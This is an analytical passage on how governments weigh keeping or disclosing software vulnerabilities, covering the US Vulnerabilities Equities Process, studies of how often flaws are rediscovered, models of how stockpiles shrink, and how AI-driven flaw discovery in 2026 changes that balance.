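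The board has options between secrecy and disclosure. It can circulate advice on protecting systems without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the maker indirectly.

An agency can withhold a flaw from the board if it is covered by an agreement with a partner or used in sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details. The agency must report these flaws to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many there are. Purchased exploits easily qualify for these exceptions, since a seller can make secrecy a condition of the sale. The charter is also executive policy, which a president can rewrite. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill to put the process into law, did not pass.

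### How many flaws the United States keeps

The size of the American stockpile is secret. Congress requires an annual report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) with an unclassified appendix. The first appendix to become public was the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Senator Ron Wyden released. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the government had considered the other ten in earlier years without disclosing them. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched.

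The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept. That figure goes to the congressional intelligence committees in a classified report, along with the number of flaws excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. If that share still held in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would imply about 32 reviewed flaws and about three kept. This rough estimate agrees with the best-known outside one, published in 2016 by Jason Healey, who also co-wrote *After the Flood*. He concluded that the government probably kept only a handful of flaws a year and had a total stock in the dozens, far below the hundreds or thousands that many people assumed.

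Both estimates could be too low because they leave out the flaws that agencies never submit, many of which may have been purchased. The 91% figure also doesn't reflect how serious the flaws are. An agency could disclose ninety minor flaws, keep nine that give access to every iPhone, and still report a disclosure rate of about 91%.

The partners in Project Glasswing used AI to find more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. That is over 3,000 times as many as the VEP disclosed in a year. Most would be useless to a spy, but if one in a thousand were useful, that would leave about 129, more than Healey's estimate of the whole American stock.

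### The holder runs the same software

Deciding to keep a flaw is always hard because the holder's own country usually runs the software too. Larkview's users might include American hospitals, banks and the agency itself. The agency can't fully protect them without a patch, and only the maker can send one to everybody. If a hostile service finds the same flaw, Americans are exposed to an attack that their own government could have prevented.

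In June 2026, a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive, classified government systems within hours during a test. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cautions that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. The official, who was unnamed and was the only source, did not claim that the model had exploited the flaws that quickly. The reports don't identify the affected software. If some of the flaws were in commercial products that foreign governments also use, the agencies would need to repair the same flaws at home that they might exploit abroad.

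The NSA has traditionally handled this dilemma with NOBUS, "nobody but us", its term for a weakness that it believes only the United States can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to use. Leaving it unrepaired puts Americans at little risk if no other country has the machines. The same reasoning might apply to a flaw that only a few brilliant specialists could find, but models like Mythos Preview have made that skill much less scarce. A judgment that nobody else could find a flaw may have been sound in 2020 and wrong by 2026, and the board reviews its old decisions only once a year.

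The trade-off can be written as a rough rule, though the charter contains no formula:

keep the flaw if V > p × H

In a simple model, an agency should keep a flaw secret for another year only if V > pH, where V is the value of a year's secret use, p is the chance that a hostile party finds the flaw during that year, and H is the harm that party could do with it. As an invented example, if a year's access is worth $30 million to the agency and a hostile discovery would cause $500 million in harm, the agency should keep the flaw as long as p is below 6%. If better AI raises p from 5% to 15%, the expected harm rises from $25 million to $75 million, and the agency should disclose the flaw.

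A large stockpile also lowers V, because an agency with forty ways into a system loses little by giving one up. Officials using the charter already have to ask whether another method would serve. Yet an agency that applied this reasoning to one flaw at a time could give up much of its stockpile without ever making an obvious mistake, so its officials might reasonably ask the board to judge the stockpile as a whole. Judging each flaw separately would also overlook the risk that a rival with an equally good model could find many of them in the same month.

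### The arguments for keeping flaws, and for disclosing them

Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the 2017 charter, gave the main argument for keeping some flaws. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as wanting to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A government that disclosed every flaw would lose sight of some of the targets it most needs to watch, and its rivals would not have to do the same.

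Disclosure also has drawbacks. A patch shows attackers where the mistake was, so users who are slow to install it can be worse off than before. The patch may also lead a target to check its records and discover an old intrusion. Every report takes up the time of whoever has to fix the flaw. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability. An agency that sent OpenSSL five hundred findings at once might do the project more harm than good.

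That last argument justifies sending maintainers the worst flaws first, but not using the rest in the meantime. An agency could easily let a delay meant to help maintainers become a reason to keep a flaw.

A government that keeps a flaw secret leaves every user of the software exposed, usually including far more of its own citizens than foreign targets. They remain exposed if the secret leaks. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers leaked, later spread through hospitals and companies in many countries. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to AI-enabled discovery in both the United States and China, and argues that disclosure can no longer be reactive and piecemeal and should be coordinated among governments, software makers and infrastructure operators.

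Disclosure seems to me the better choice for most AI-found flaws, because if one model can find a flaw easily today, somebody else's model will probably find it soon. The case for disclosure is weakest for flaws that depend on something a rival can't buy, such as physical access to rare equipment, but an AI search of public code is least likely to find those.

### A review board faced with thousands of flaws

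In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that an AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities requires changes to the process for keeping them, and that the United States should move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Their view carries weight because Daniel publicly defended the VEP after Heartbleed, and Healey's estimate had been one of the more reassuring accounts of how it worked.

A rough calculation supports their concern. If an agency's model found 1,000 exploitable flaws a month and the board spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 167 hours a month, a full-time job for senior officials from ten agencies. They would still have no time to study how a hospital or a power company uses the software, which the defensive questions require.

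Flaws would probably wait in a queue for review and stay secret while they waited. The charter's preference for disclosure would then have little effect, because the government would keep every flaw it had not yet reviewed. The government could instead set a deadline, after which it would automatically disclose a flaw to the software's maker unless the board had voted to keep it. It could also decide by category, for example by disclosing every flaw in software that American infrastructure relies on. An agency would probably object that either rule gives away good exploits along with trivial ones. But its staff could still argue for exceptions, and they would have to choose which ones were worth the board's time.

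### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The main American policy response to AI-found flaws is to receive and repair them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, confirms the ones found and helps distribute patches. Companies take part by "voluntary collaboration".

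The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in July. At its launch, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, whose department includes the NSA, promised "to relentlessly patch vulnerabilities" (White House, 2026). Confirmed flaws go to software makers through VINCE, a reporting platform that CISA already used. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle adds to existing disclosure programmes rather than replacing them. By late October, Gold Eagle was preparing to use AI to sort hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The article quotes CISA official Jay Gazlay as saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored".

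Neither the order nor Gold Eagle requires the NSA to disclose anything. The order doesn't mention the VEP, and the launch announcement doesn't mention the NSA's own holdings. In July 2026 the NSA joined CISA and agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in issuing guidance on good disclosure practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. That guidance is for others and doesn't bind the NSA itself. Hegseth's promise is a statement of intent, and decisions to keep a flaw are still made through the VEP.

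The order may even help the NSA find more flaws. It has the agency's director decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", and it lets developers voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An agency could use that time to search widely used software for flaws before most defenders had the same tool. The order allows conditions on use, so a developer could ask for terms that forbid this, but the public would have no obvious way to learn what those terms were.

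Gold Eagle also gives the government early knowledge of other people's discoveries, which is the feature of China's rule that most worries Western analysts. The important difference is that American companies can decline to take part, while suppliers in China must report flaws within 48 hours. Still, companies need to know who inside the government can read what they submit. As of late July, the administration had not published confidentiality rules for submissions or explained how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Without published rules that keep submissions from the NSA's hackers, a cautious company might bypass Gold Eagle and send its findings directly to the software's maker.

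### When the holder is an AI developer

Anthropic came to hold a very large number of undisclosed vulnerabilities as a side effect of trying to get flaws fixed, because it had to keep the details secret until patches were ready. Such an embargo differs from a stockpile in purpose, but a thief or an unscrupulous employee could use the files in the same way.

Anthropic's policy limits how long it withholds a flaw's technical details after reporting it. Maintainers usually get 90 days to release a patch, and Anthropic then allows up to another 45 before it publishes the details. No deadline applied to the 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported in May. The delay in reporting them was understandable, because maintainers were already struggling with the reports they had. But the policy puts time pressure mainly on the people who repair software, with no equivalent pressure on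 Anthropic to report what it finds.

No public rule requires an AI developer to report an unexploited flaw that its model finds in someone else's product. The framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement for new models. American criminal law punishes people who break into computers, and the order directs prosecutors to pursue those who use AI to do it, but knowing about a flaw is not a crime. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products that attackers are already exploiting.

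Developers have good reasons to disclose. Their customers run the affected software, and a company caught hoarding flaws would lose the trust its business depends on. OpenAI said it was reporting the two zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found during testing. These incentives may be enough for a company that sells to the public, but they are weaker for one whose most important customer is an intelligence agency. Anthropic now serves both kinds of customer. There is no public evidence that it gives the NSA its embargoed findings, but no publicly known rule forbids it from doing so.

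The knowledge has also spread well beyond the developers. The Decoder reported that by June Anthropic had extended Mythos access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. In October Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, told Reuters that he knew of "a bunch of additional severe vulnerabilities" in critical software that were not yet public, according to Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*. The VEP was designed on the assumption that government agencies held the most important secrets, and it has no authority over Prince.

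### The cryptography warning of December 2026

An unusual disclosure at the end of 2026 concerned encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps messages and files private. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to repair than the mistake in Larkview, because every program that uses the method has to switch to a different one.

On 30 November Anthropic published a method, found with unreleased Claude models, that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are two new standards meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The company said the method had no practical use against current systems. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it.

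Two days later the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption methods. It urged the operators of classified and military networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That statement would still be accurate if the threat were narrow or a few years away.

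A US official told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's paper. The official declined to name the companies behind that discovery. The warning had at first looked like a response to Anthropic's paper, and Otto (2026) connected the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The guidance fits the official's account. It leaves the two new standards unchanged, as Matishak and Martin (2026) observe in *Feds*, and tells operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and sign software. It does not claim that anyone has broken those methods. Prince confirmed that he knew more than he could say, writing "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post quoted by WPXI's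 *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

The companies told the government about a weakness that an intelligence agency would value highly, though no public rule required them to. The government then urged everyone to upgrade while keeping the discovery secret. This closely resembles one of the charter's intermediate options, giving out protective advice without disclosing the flaw. Officials have not said whether the review board considered the matter.

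The NSA, or any other state whose own models find the weakness, could in principle use it while Americans repair their systems. The Larkview exploit is worthless against users who have installed the patch, but whoever can break an encryption method can keep reading the old messages they recorded, even after everyone has moved to a new one. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere do the same.

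## How long an undisclosed vulnerability stays secret

An official deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to estimate p, the chance that a hostile party finds it within a year. In the earlier invented example, the agency should keep its flaw secret only if p is below 6%. Officials had little published data until 2017, when two research teams measured how often outsiders rediscover a flaw. Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated about 5.7% a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris initially estimated 15 to 20% in *Taking Stock* (2017). The agency in the example would keep its flaw secret if it used RAND's figure and disclose it if it used the higher one.

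Both teams studied flaws that people found in 2017 or earlier, often with fuzzers. Their results are a baseline for judging what AI search has changed since 2025, but they don't measure how long a vulnerability stays secret now.

### A private team's exploits, 2002 to 2016

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a research group that they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection probably resembles what a capable state would hold. The data exclude another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive.

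Three analysts went through the code and its documentation to establish when BUSBY had found each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for signs that an outsider had found it too. They counted an exploit as dead from the day an outsider published any flaw it relied on, even if that person thought it was an ordinary bug. By March 2016, outsiders had exposed 75 of the exploits, and 66 were still secret and worked on current software. Of the rest, software makers had unknowingly disabled 21 by rewriting code, 13 affected products that were no longer maintained, BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself, and the status of 24 was uncertain.

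Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with usable records stayed secret for a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within 1.5 years and half within 5.1 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Many exploits were still secret when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which treats each of those as having lasted at least as long as the researchers could observe it. Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have left out the longest-lasting ones and given too low a figure. Because so many were still secret, the mean rests partly on extrapolation.

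To see whether a holder could predict which flaws will last, Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code. They found no statistically significant differences, but each group had so few deaths that they could have missed all but large differences. Exploits that relied on purchased flaws did seem to fare worse. BUSBY had nine exploits that used flaws bought from outsiders, and seven of them died, after an average of about 17 months. The sample is small, but an agency that buys part of its stockpile might expect those flaws to die sooner.

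The 6.9-year figure measures how long a flaw stays secret, but an exploit can stop being useful before its flaw is discovered. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost most of their exploits because the software maker changed the code for unrelated reasons, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. The survival calculation excluded the 21 exploits that BUSBY lost to such code changes. These exploits still work against old versions, such as the one on the forgotten warehouse machine in the Larkview example, but a holder interested in up-to-date targets should expect to lose exploits faster than the 6.9-year figure suggests. One team of developers preferred its exploits to expire after about 18 months, so that customers would come back for new ones.

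### Duplicate reports in public records

Herr and colleagues had no access to a secret collection, so they measured how often two different people reported the same serious flaw to a software maker before the maker published a patch. In the July 2017 version of their study, which covered more than 4,300 flaws according to Naked Security, they reported that 15 to 20% were rediscovered within a year, and up to 23% for Android.

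They published a correction in October. For Chrome, they had trusted the label "duplicate" in Google's public bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates itself, and others were repeat reports from one person. Checking the records by hand and applying stricter rules reduced the Firefox figure from 17.1% to 14.0% and gave these totals:

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
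|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Someone connected with the project told the researchers that OpenSSL might patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for anyone else to report it. The project's records are also incomplete. Heartbleed had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. OpenSSL credited only Mehta, so the table does not count Heartbleed as a duplicate.

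In the July version, Herr and colleagues also estimated that up to a third of the zero-days that defenders caught attackers using each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They withdrew the estimate in October because nobody outside the government knows how an agency's flaws differ from those in a public bug database.

### Why the two figures differ

The teams studied different kinds of searcher. BUSBY's staff were professionals who chose flaws for their value in an operation, and Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found the same ones. The people reporting flaws in Chrome or Android were a large group, many of them hoping for a reward from the maker and often using similar tools on the same code. Members of such a group find the same flaws more often, especially the easier ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for software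 makers, told Herr and colleagues that outsiders rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers of severity.

The two studies also timed flaws differently. Ablon and Bogart started counting when BUSBY found a flaw and continued for years. Herr and colleagues started when somebody told the maker and stopped at the patch, since few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Their 12.7% is therefore the share of flaws that a second party reported during a repair period of varying length, though they describe the range for individual programs, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, as rediscovery within a year. Most duplicates arrived quickly. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report after one month and 20.2% after three.

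Part of the gap, however, comes from how the RAND study calculated its figure. If exploits live 6.9 years on average and die at a steady rate, about 13.5% should die each year, more than twice the study's 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart got the lower figure by taking the median share of exploits that died in one-year windows. That share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. They also used a wider set of exploits for this calculation, including some whose status they didn't know, which lowers the percentage. A figure nearer 13% better reflects the average risk in a year, including the bad years, and it brings the two studies close together.

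Neither team could detect the event that matters most to a holder, which is a rival agency finding the same flaw and keeping quiet. No database records such a find, so the flaw still looks secret. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but could not get one, so they used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption. The nearest thing to a sample from a real state's stockpile is the NSA material that leaked in 2016 and 2017. Herr and colleagues counted five serious flaws in it. Somebody else had already found and used one of them, and the software's maker had patched it. They warn against reading much into a rate of one in five, because nobody knows how the leaked flaws compare with the ones that did not leak.

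### A model of a shrinking stockpile

Ablon and Bogart's calculation assumes that an exploit faces the same risk of exposure at every age. With that assumption, a stockpile shrinks in the way a radioactive material decays. If h is the yearly loss rate, then

share of the stockpile left after t years = e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. The mean life of a flaw is 1/h, so a mean life of 6.9 years corresponds to a loss rate of about 0.145. The loss over a full year is 13.5%, slightly less than h, because the stockpile gets smaller as the year goes on.

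A holder that started with 50 flaws and added none would have about 32 left after three years. If other people's searches tripled the loss rate, a flaw's mean life would fall to 2.3 years, and only about 14 would remain at that point.

Most holders keep adding flaws. The stockpile stops growing when the number lost each year equals the number coming in, which gives

steady stockpile = flaws added per year × mean life

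If an agency added ten flaws a year, its stockpile would level off at 69. If the loss rate tripled, the stockpile would level off at 23, and the agency would need to add 30 a year to get back to 69. Healey's estimate that the United States kept a handful of flaws a year is consistent with his estimate that it held dozens in total, since five a year for 6.9 years comes to about 35.

A holder could in principle offset any loss rate by finding flaws faster. If AI made both losses and discoveries ten times as fast, the stockpile would stay the same size, but each flaw would last about eight months on average instead of 6.9 years. BUSBY's developers typically needed 22 days to build an exploit, which is under 1% of 6.9 years but about 9% of eight months. Testing and approval would also have to fit into those eight months, so slow procedures would use up a much larger share of each flaw's life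 than before.

A constant loss rate fits the RAND data quite well, except at the start. It implies that a quarter of exploits are lost within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. The observed times were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years. Early losses may be faster because outsiders find the easier flaws first, leaving the harder ones. If so, a flaw found last month is more likely to be discovered soon than one that has stayed secret for five years. A stockpile that an AI system built in a single summer would consist entirely of newly found flaws, so it would probably lose more in its first two years than a constant rate predicts.

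Losses also come in bunches. Ablon and Bogart note that when someone publishes one flaw, others often look for similar ones nearby and find them. A holder with forty flaws in the same component might lose none for three years and then most of them in a month. The formula gives the average over many such histories, so it is of limited help to an agency planning an operation for a particular month.

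### Chains are more fragile than single flaws

A chain fails when it loses any one of its links. If each of its k flaws has the same loss rate and the losses are independent, then

chance that the whole chain survives t years = e^(−kht)

At RAND's loss rate, a single flaw has an 87% chance of staying secret for a year, and a chain of three has a 65% chance. The chain lasts 2.3 years on average, a third as long as a single flaw. These figures are slightly pessimistic because some of the 127 exploits Ablon and Bogart studied were chains, and they counted an exploit as dead when outsiders found any of its flaws. A single flaw therefore probably lasts somewhat longer than 6.9 years. The group that included chained exploits had a shorter mean life of 3.9 years, as the formula predicts, but it was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.4 years.

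One careful audit of a browser could also expose two links in the chain at once, so the chain would break once instead of at two separate times. The formula slightly underestimates how long a chain lasts when losses overlap like this.

Spare flaws help much more. Suppose the holder has two interchangeable flaws for each of the three links, so that a link fails only when both are gone. The chance of still having a working chain after a year rises from 65% to about 95%. At three times the loss rate, it rises from 27% to about 67%. A large stockpile is therefore useful even to an agency that uses only a few flaws at a time, because it can replace a broken link without waiting for a new discovery. The calculation assumes that the spares are interchangeable, but in practice the agency's developers would have to fit each one into the chain and retest the chain.

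### Whether patching can exhaust a rival

If the United States finds a flaw and discloses it, the patch might also fix a flaw that China was keeping for an attack. How often this happens depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a rival secretly holds 20 flaws in a program, and defenders find and repair 100 flaws there at random. If the program contains 400 flaws that somebody could find, the defenders have fixed a quarter of them, and the rival loses about five. If it contains 40,000, the defenders would have to repeat the effort about twenty times to fix one of the rival's flaws.

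Security specialists have argued for two decades about how often different people find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla contended in 2005 that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run. That is reasonable if flaws are so plentiful that an attacker would rarely find the same one as the person who reports it. Andy Ozment replied the same year that Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws in its security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer argued that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. If it then had them repaired, rivals would gradually run out of flaws to use. Schneier thought at the time that flaws were plentiful and that overlap would therefore be small. In 2017 he helped write *Taking Stock*, which reported more overlap than RAND had. That result gives Geer's side some support,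 though mainly for the popular programs in the sample.

Counting reported flaws doesn't settle the matter, because the count leaves out flaws nobody has reported. Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD ranged from zero to about 33 per million lines of code. Those figures could not include the flaw that Mythos Preview found there twenty years later, although it was already in the code.

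Ablon and Bogart point out that low overlap may also mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are few and very hard to find. In either case an agency could argue for secrecy, since a rival is unlikely to have the same flaw and disclosure protects users only a little. The difference matters when searching gets easier. If flaws are few and hard to find, better tools lead everybody to the same ones, so rediscovery rises sharply and the defenders' patches empty the rival's stockpile along with the holder's own. If flaws are plentiful, everyone can find many more with little overlap. An agency can't determine which explanation is right from a figure of 6% or 13% that predates AI search.

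Programmers also add new code every week, and some of it contains new flaws. Ablon and Bogart observe that rewriting a product can turn one with few exploitable flaws into one with many, or the reverse. Patching reduces the number of flaws in a program only if its maker removes them faster than its programmers add them. This is more likely with an old, stable library than with a browser that changes every month.

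### Estimating the total from two searches

There is a way to estimate the number of flaws nobody has found yet, using the overlap between two searches. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m appear in both, then

estimated total N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

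Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 150, with 15 in common. The first team had then already found 10% of the second team's flaws. If the second team searched at random, the first team had found about 10% of all the flaws in the program, so the total is about 2,000. This estimate is quite uncertain, because the overlap could easily have been 11 or 19 by chance, which would have given a total of about 2,700 or 1,600.

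Real teams don't search at random. If both run the same fuzzer, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 60 shared flaws instead of 15, the formula gives 500, although the program hasn't changed. The same happens when some flaws are easier to find, because both teams find those. Researchers also watch each other. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known specialists who published flaws they had found in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following them would have learned that the scanner was worth searching.

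If the two teams use very different methods, the estimate will be too high. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing often turns up different flaws from those people find by reading code. If one team fuzzed and the other read, they might find only three flaws in common, and the formula would give 10,000. It is therefore safest to treat an estimate of N as a rough count of the flaws that searchers with those particular tools could find.

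The same bias matters for exclusivity. In the example, the second team also holds 15 of the first team's 200 flaws, so the first has 185 to itself. If the two teams were rival agencies using the same AI model in much the same way, they might share 60 flaws or more, and the first agency could not tell which ones.

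## What happens to a stockpile when defenders search with AI too

A rival that finds one of the flaws in a holder's stockpile may also keep it secret, but a software maker that finds the same flaw will patch it. A maker with a good AI model therefore threatens the size of a stockpile more than a rival with the same model does. Large makers have had such models since the spring of 2026, and specialists disagree about whether these companies can repair flaws fast enough to empty anyone's stockpile.

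### The argument that flaws will run out

Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, argued in August 2026 that governments may soon run short of flaws to exploit. His argument starts from an informal bargain over encryption. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, popularised the phrase "going dark" for the growing difficulty of reading encrypted messages and phones. Governments mostly bought hacking tools instead of forcing companies to build in backdoors, which are deliberate ways past the encryption. SC Media's *Cryptography expert* describes this arrangement as an "uneasy truce".

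The truce over backdoors depends on a supply of software flaws. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that companies can now search their own code continuously and patch flaws before anyone writes exploits for them. Green expects major programs to run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years. He fears that governments would then go back to demanding backdoors, which would weaken the software for everybody.

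Some people in the exploit trade agree with him about the supply. Luna Tong, who worked at two companies that developed exploits for governments, expects the current gold rush to be short and scarcity to follow, according to Assodigitale's *Matthew Green* (2026). Others expect AI to help attackers find more complicated flaws, and think the new protections in phones are a bigger obstacle than AI. Schneier expects defenders to end up with the advantage, because as models get better at writing software, they should also get better at making it secure.

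Two years looks too short for most programs, though, because some evidence suggests that flaws are plentiful. The security firm Xint claims, in Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), that it reproduced Mythos Preview's findings in FreeBSD and FFmpeg and then found 12 more zero-days in the same code. The firm was promoting its own work, but if the claim holds, a good search can still leave many flaws for the next one to find. AI also writes new code, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that much of it will stay on networks for a long time.

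Defenders may not have to find every flaw. Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's Secure by Design guidance, told a conference run by AI Engineer (2026) that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar classes. A software maker can block a whole class, including flaws nobody has found yet, by adopting a control such as a programming language that prevents memory errors. If the maker rewrote a program in such a language, a holder with thirty memory errors in that program could lose all of them at once.

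### The argument that repair cannot keep up

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (July 2026), Jason Healey predicts that AI will find tens of thousands of flaws faster than anyone can repair them, because a model can find flaws alone, while a repair needs engineers to test it and managers to accept the disruption. He expects a return to the period when the SQL Slammer worm spread across the internet in minutes, in January 2003. The investment bank where he worked on the security team cut itself off for a week while staff patched its machines.

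Healey and Green disagree less about the long-term outcome than about the years before it. Healey accepts that a more secure generation of software may follow, but only after "years of hell". In the meantime, he expects AI defences to help mainly the best-funded "security one percent" and the customers of the largest AI companies and platforms.

If Healey is right, a stockpile still loses value, but in a different way. The holder keeps its access to badly maintained networks, but anyone else, including a criminal, can enter them using a flaw published a month earlier. Zero-days then matter mainly against the few targets that patch promptly.

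Microsoft's experience supports him. According to a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished in August 2026, a Microsoft manager told colleagues that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April alone, it had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. If Microsoft struggles to keep up, a volunteer project has little chance of doing so.

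### Measuring Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026) was the first detailed measurement of how access to Mythos Preview affected software makers. It compared 13 companies that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies that could not get it because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. The data covered the 176,384 vulnerabilities that received a standard public identifier between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database.

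A simple before-and-after count could mislead, since something else might have raised disclosures everywhere that spring. Mosk therefore measured how much more the Glasswing companies' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' did. With N as the number of vulnerabilities that a company disclosed in a month, his equation is

log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access

where access is 1 once the company has the model and 0 before. The company effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect absorbs whatever changed for everyone. He estimated β at 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 119%. That is roughly 36 more per company per month, on top of 29. The estimate depends on the comparison group.

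| Comparison group | Period | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese companies | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | 119% |
| The 27 Chinese companies that Mosk identified by name | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | about 90% |
| 26 large companies outside China | Oct 2025–May 2026 | about 40% |
| 267 Chinese companies, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | none (−3%) |

The 40% figure is lower partly because that comparison stops in May, when the rise was still growing and before some of the 26 companies may have gained access. It is also statistically weaker. But the 26 could use the public American models, which Chinese companies could not, so part of the 119% may reflect American AI in general. Mosk tested for this by estimating a separate change for the Glasswing companies from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and still found an effect of Mythos Preview.

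The extra flaws were not trivial. High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%, although "high-impact" here means above the median for potential damage, a much wider group than the critical flaws a spy would want. Memory errors roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm. The companies were not clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the companies' own teams each went from about four published finds a month to 32.

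This suggests that a holder would lose flaws much faster. If its loss rate rose in proportion to disclosures, the mean life of a flaw would fall from 6.9 years in the earlier loss-rate model to a little over three. The stockpile of a holder that added ten flaws a year would then level off at about 32 instead of 69. These estimates assume that software makers are as likely to find the holder's flaws as any others, which nobody outside an intelligence agency can check.

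Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who search other companies' software, often for a reward. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' code outside China. They were as likely as before to be active each month. Part of the decline may reflect an earlier trend, and the numbers per person are small. Still, a holder cannot assume that flaws in less prominent products will stay undiscovered because the makers lack Mythos Preview, since some of the researchers it displaced now search those products.

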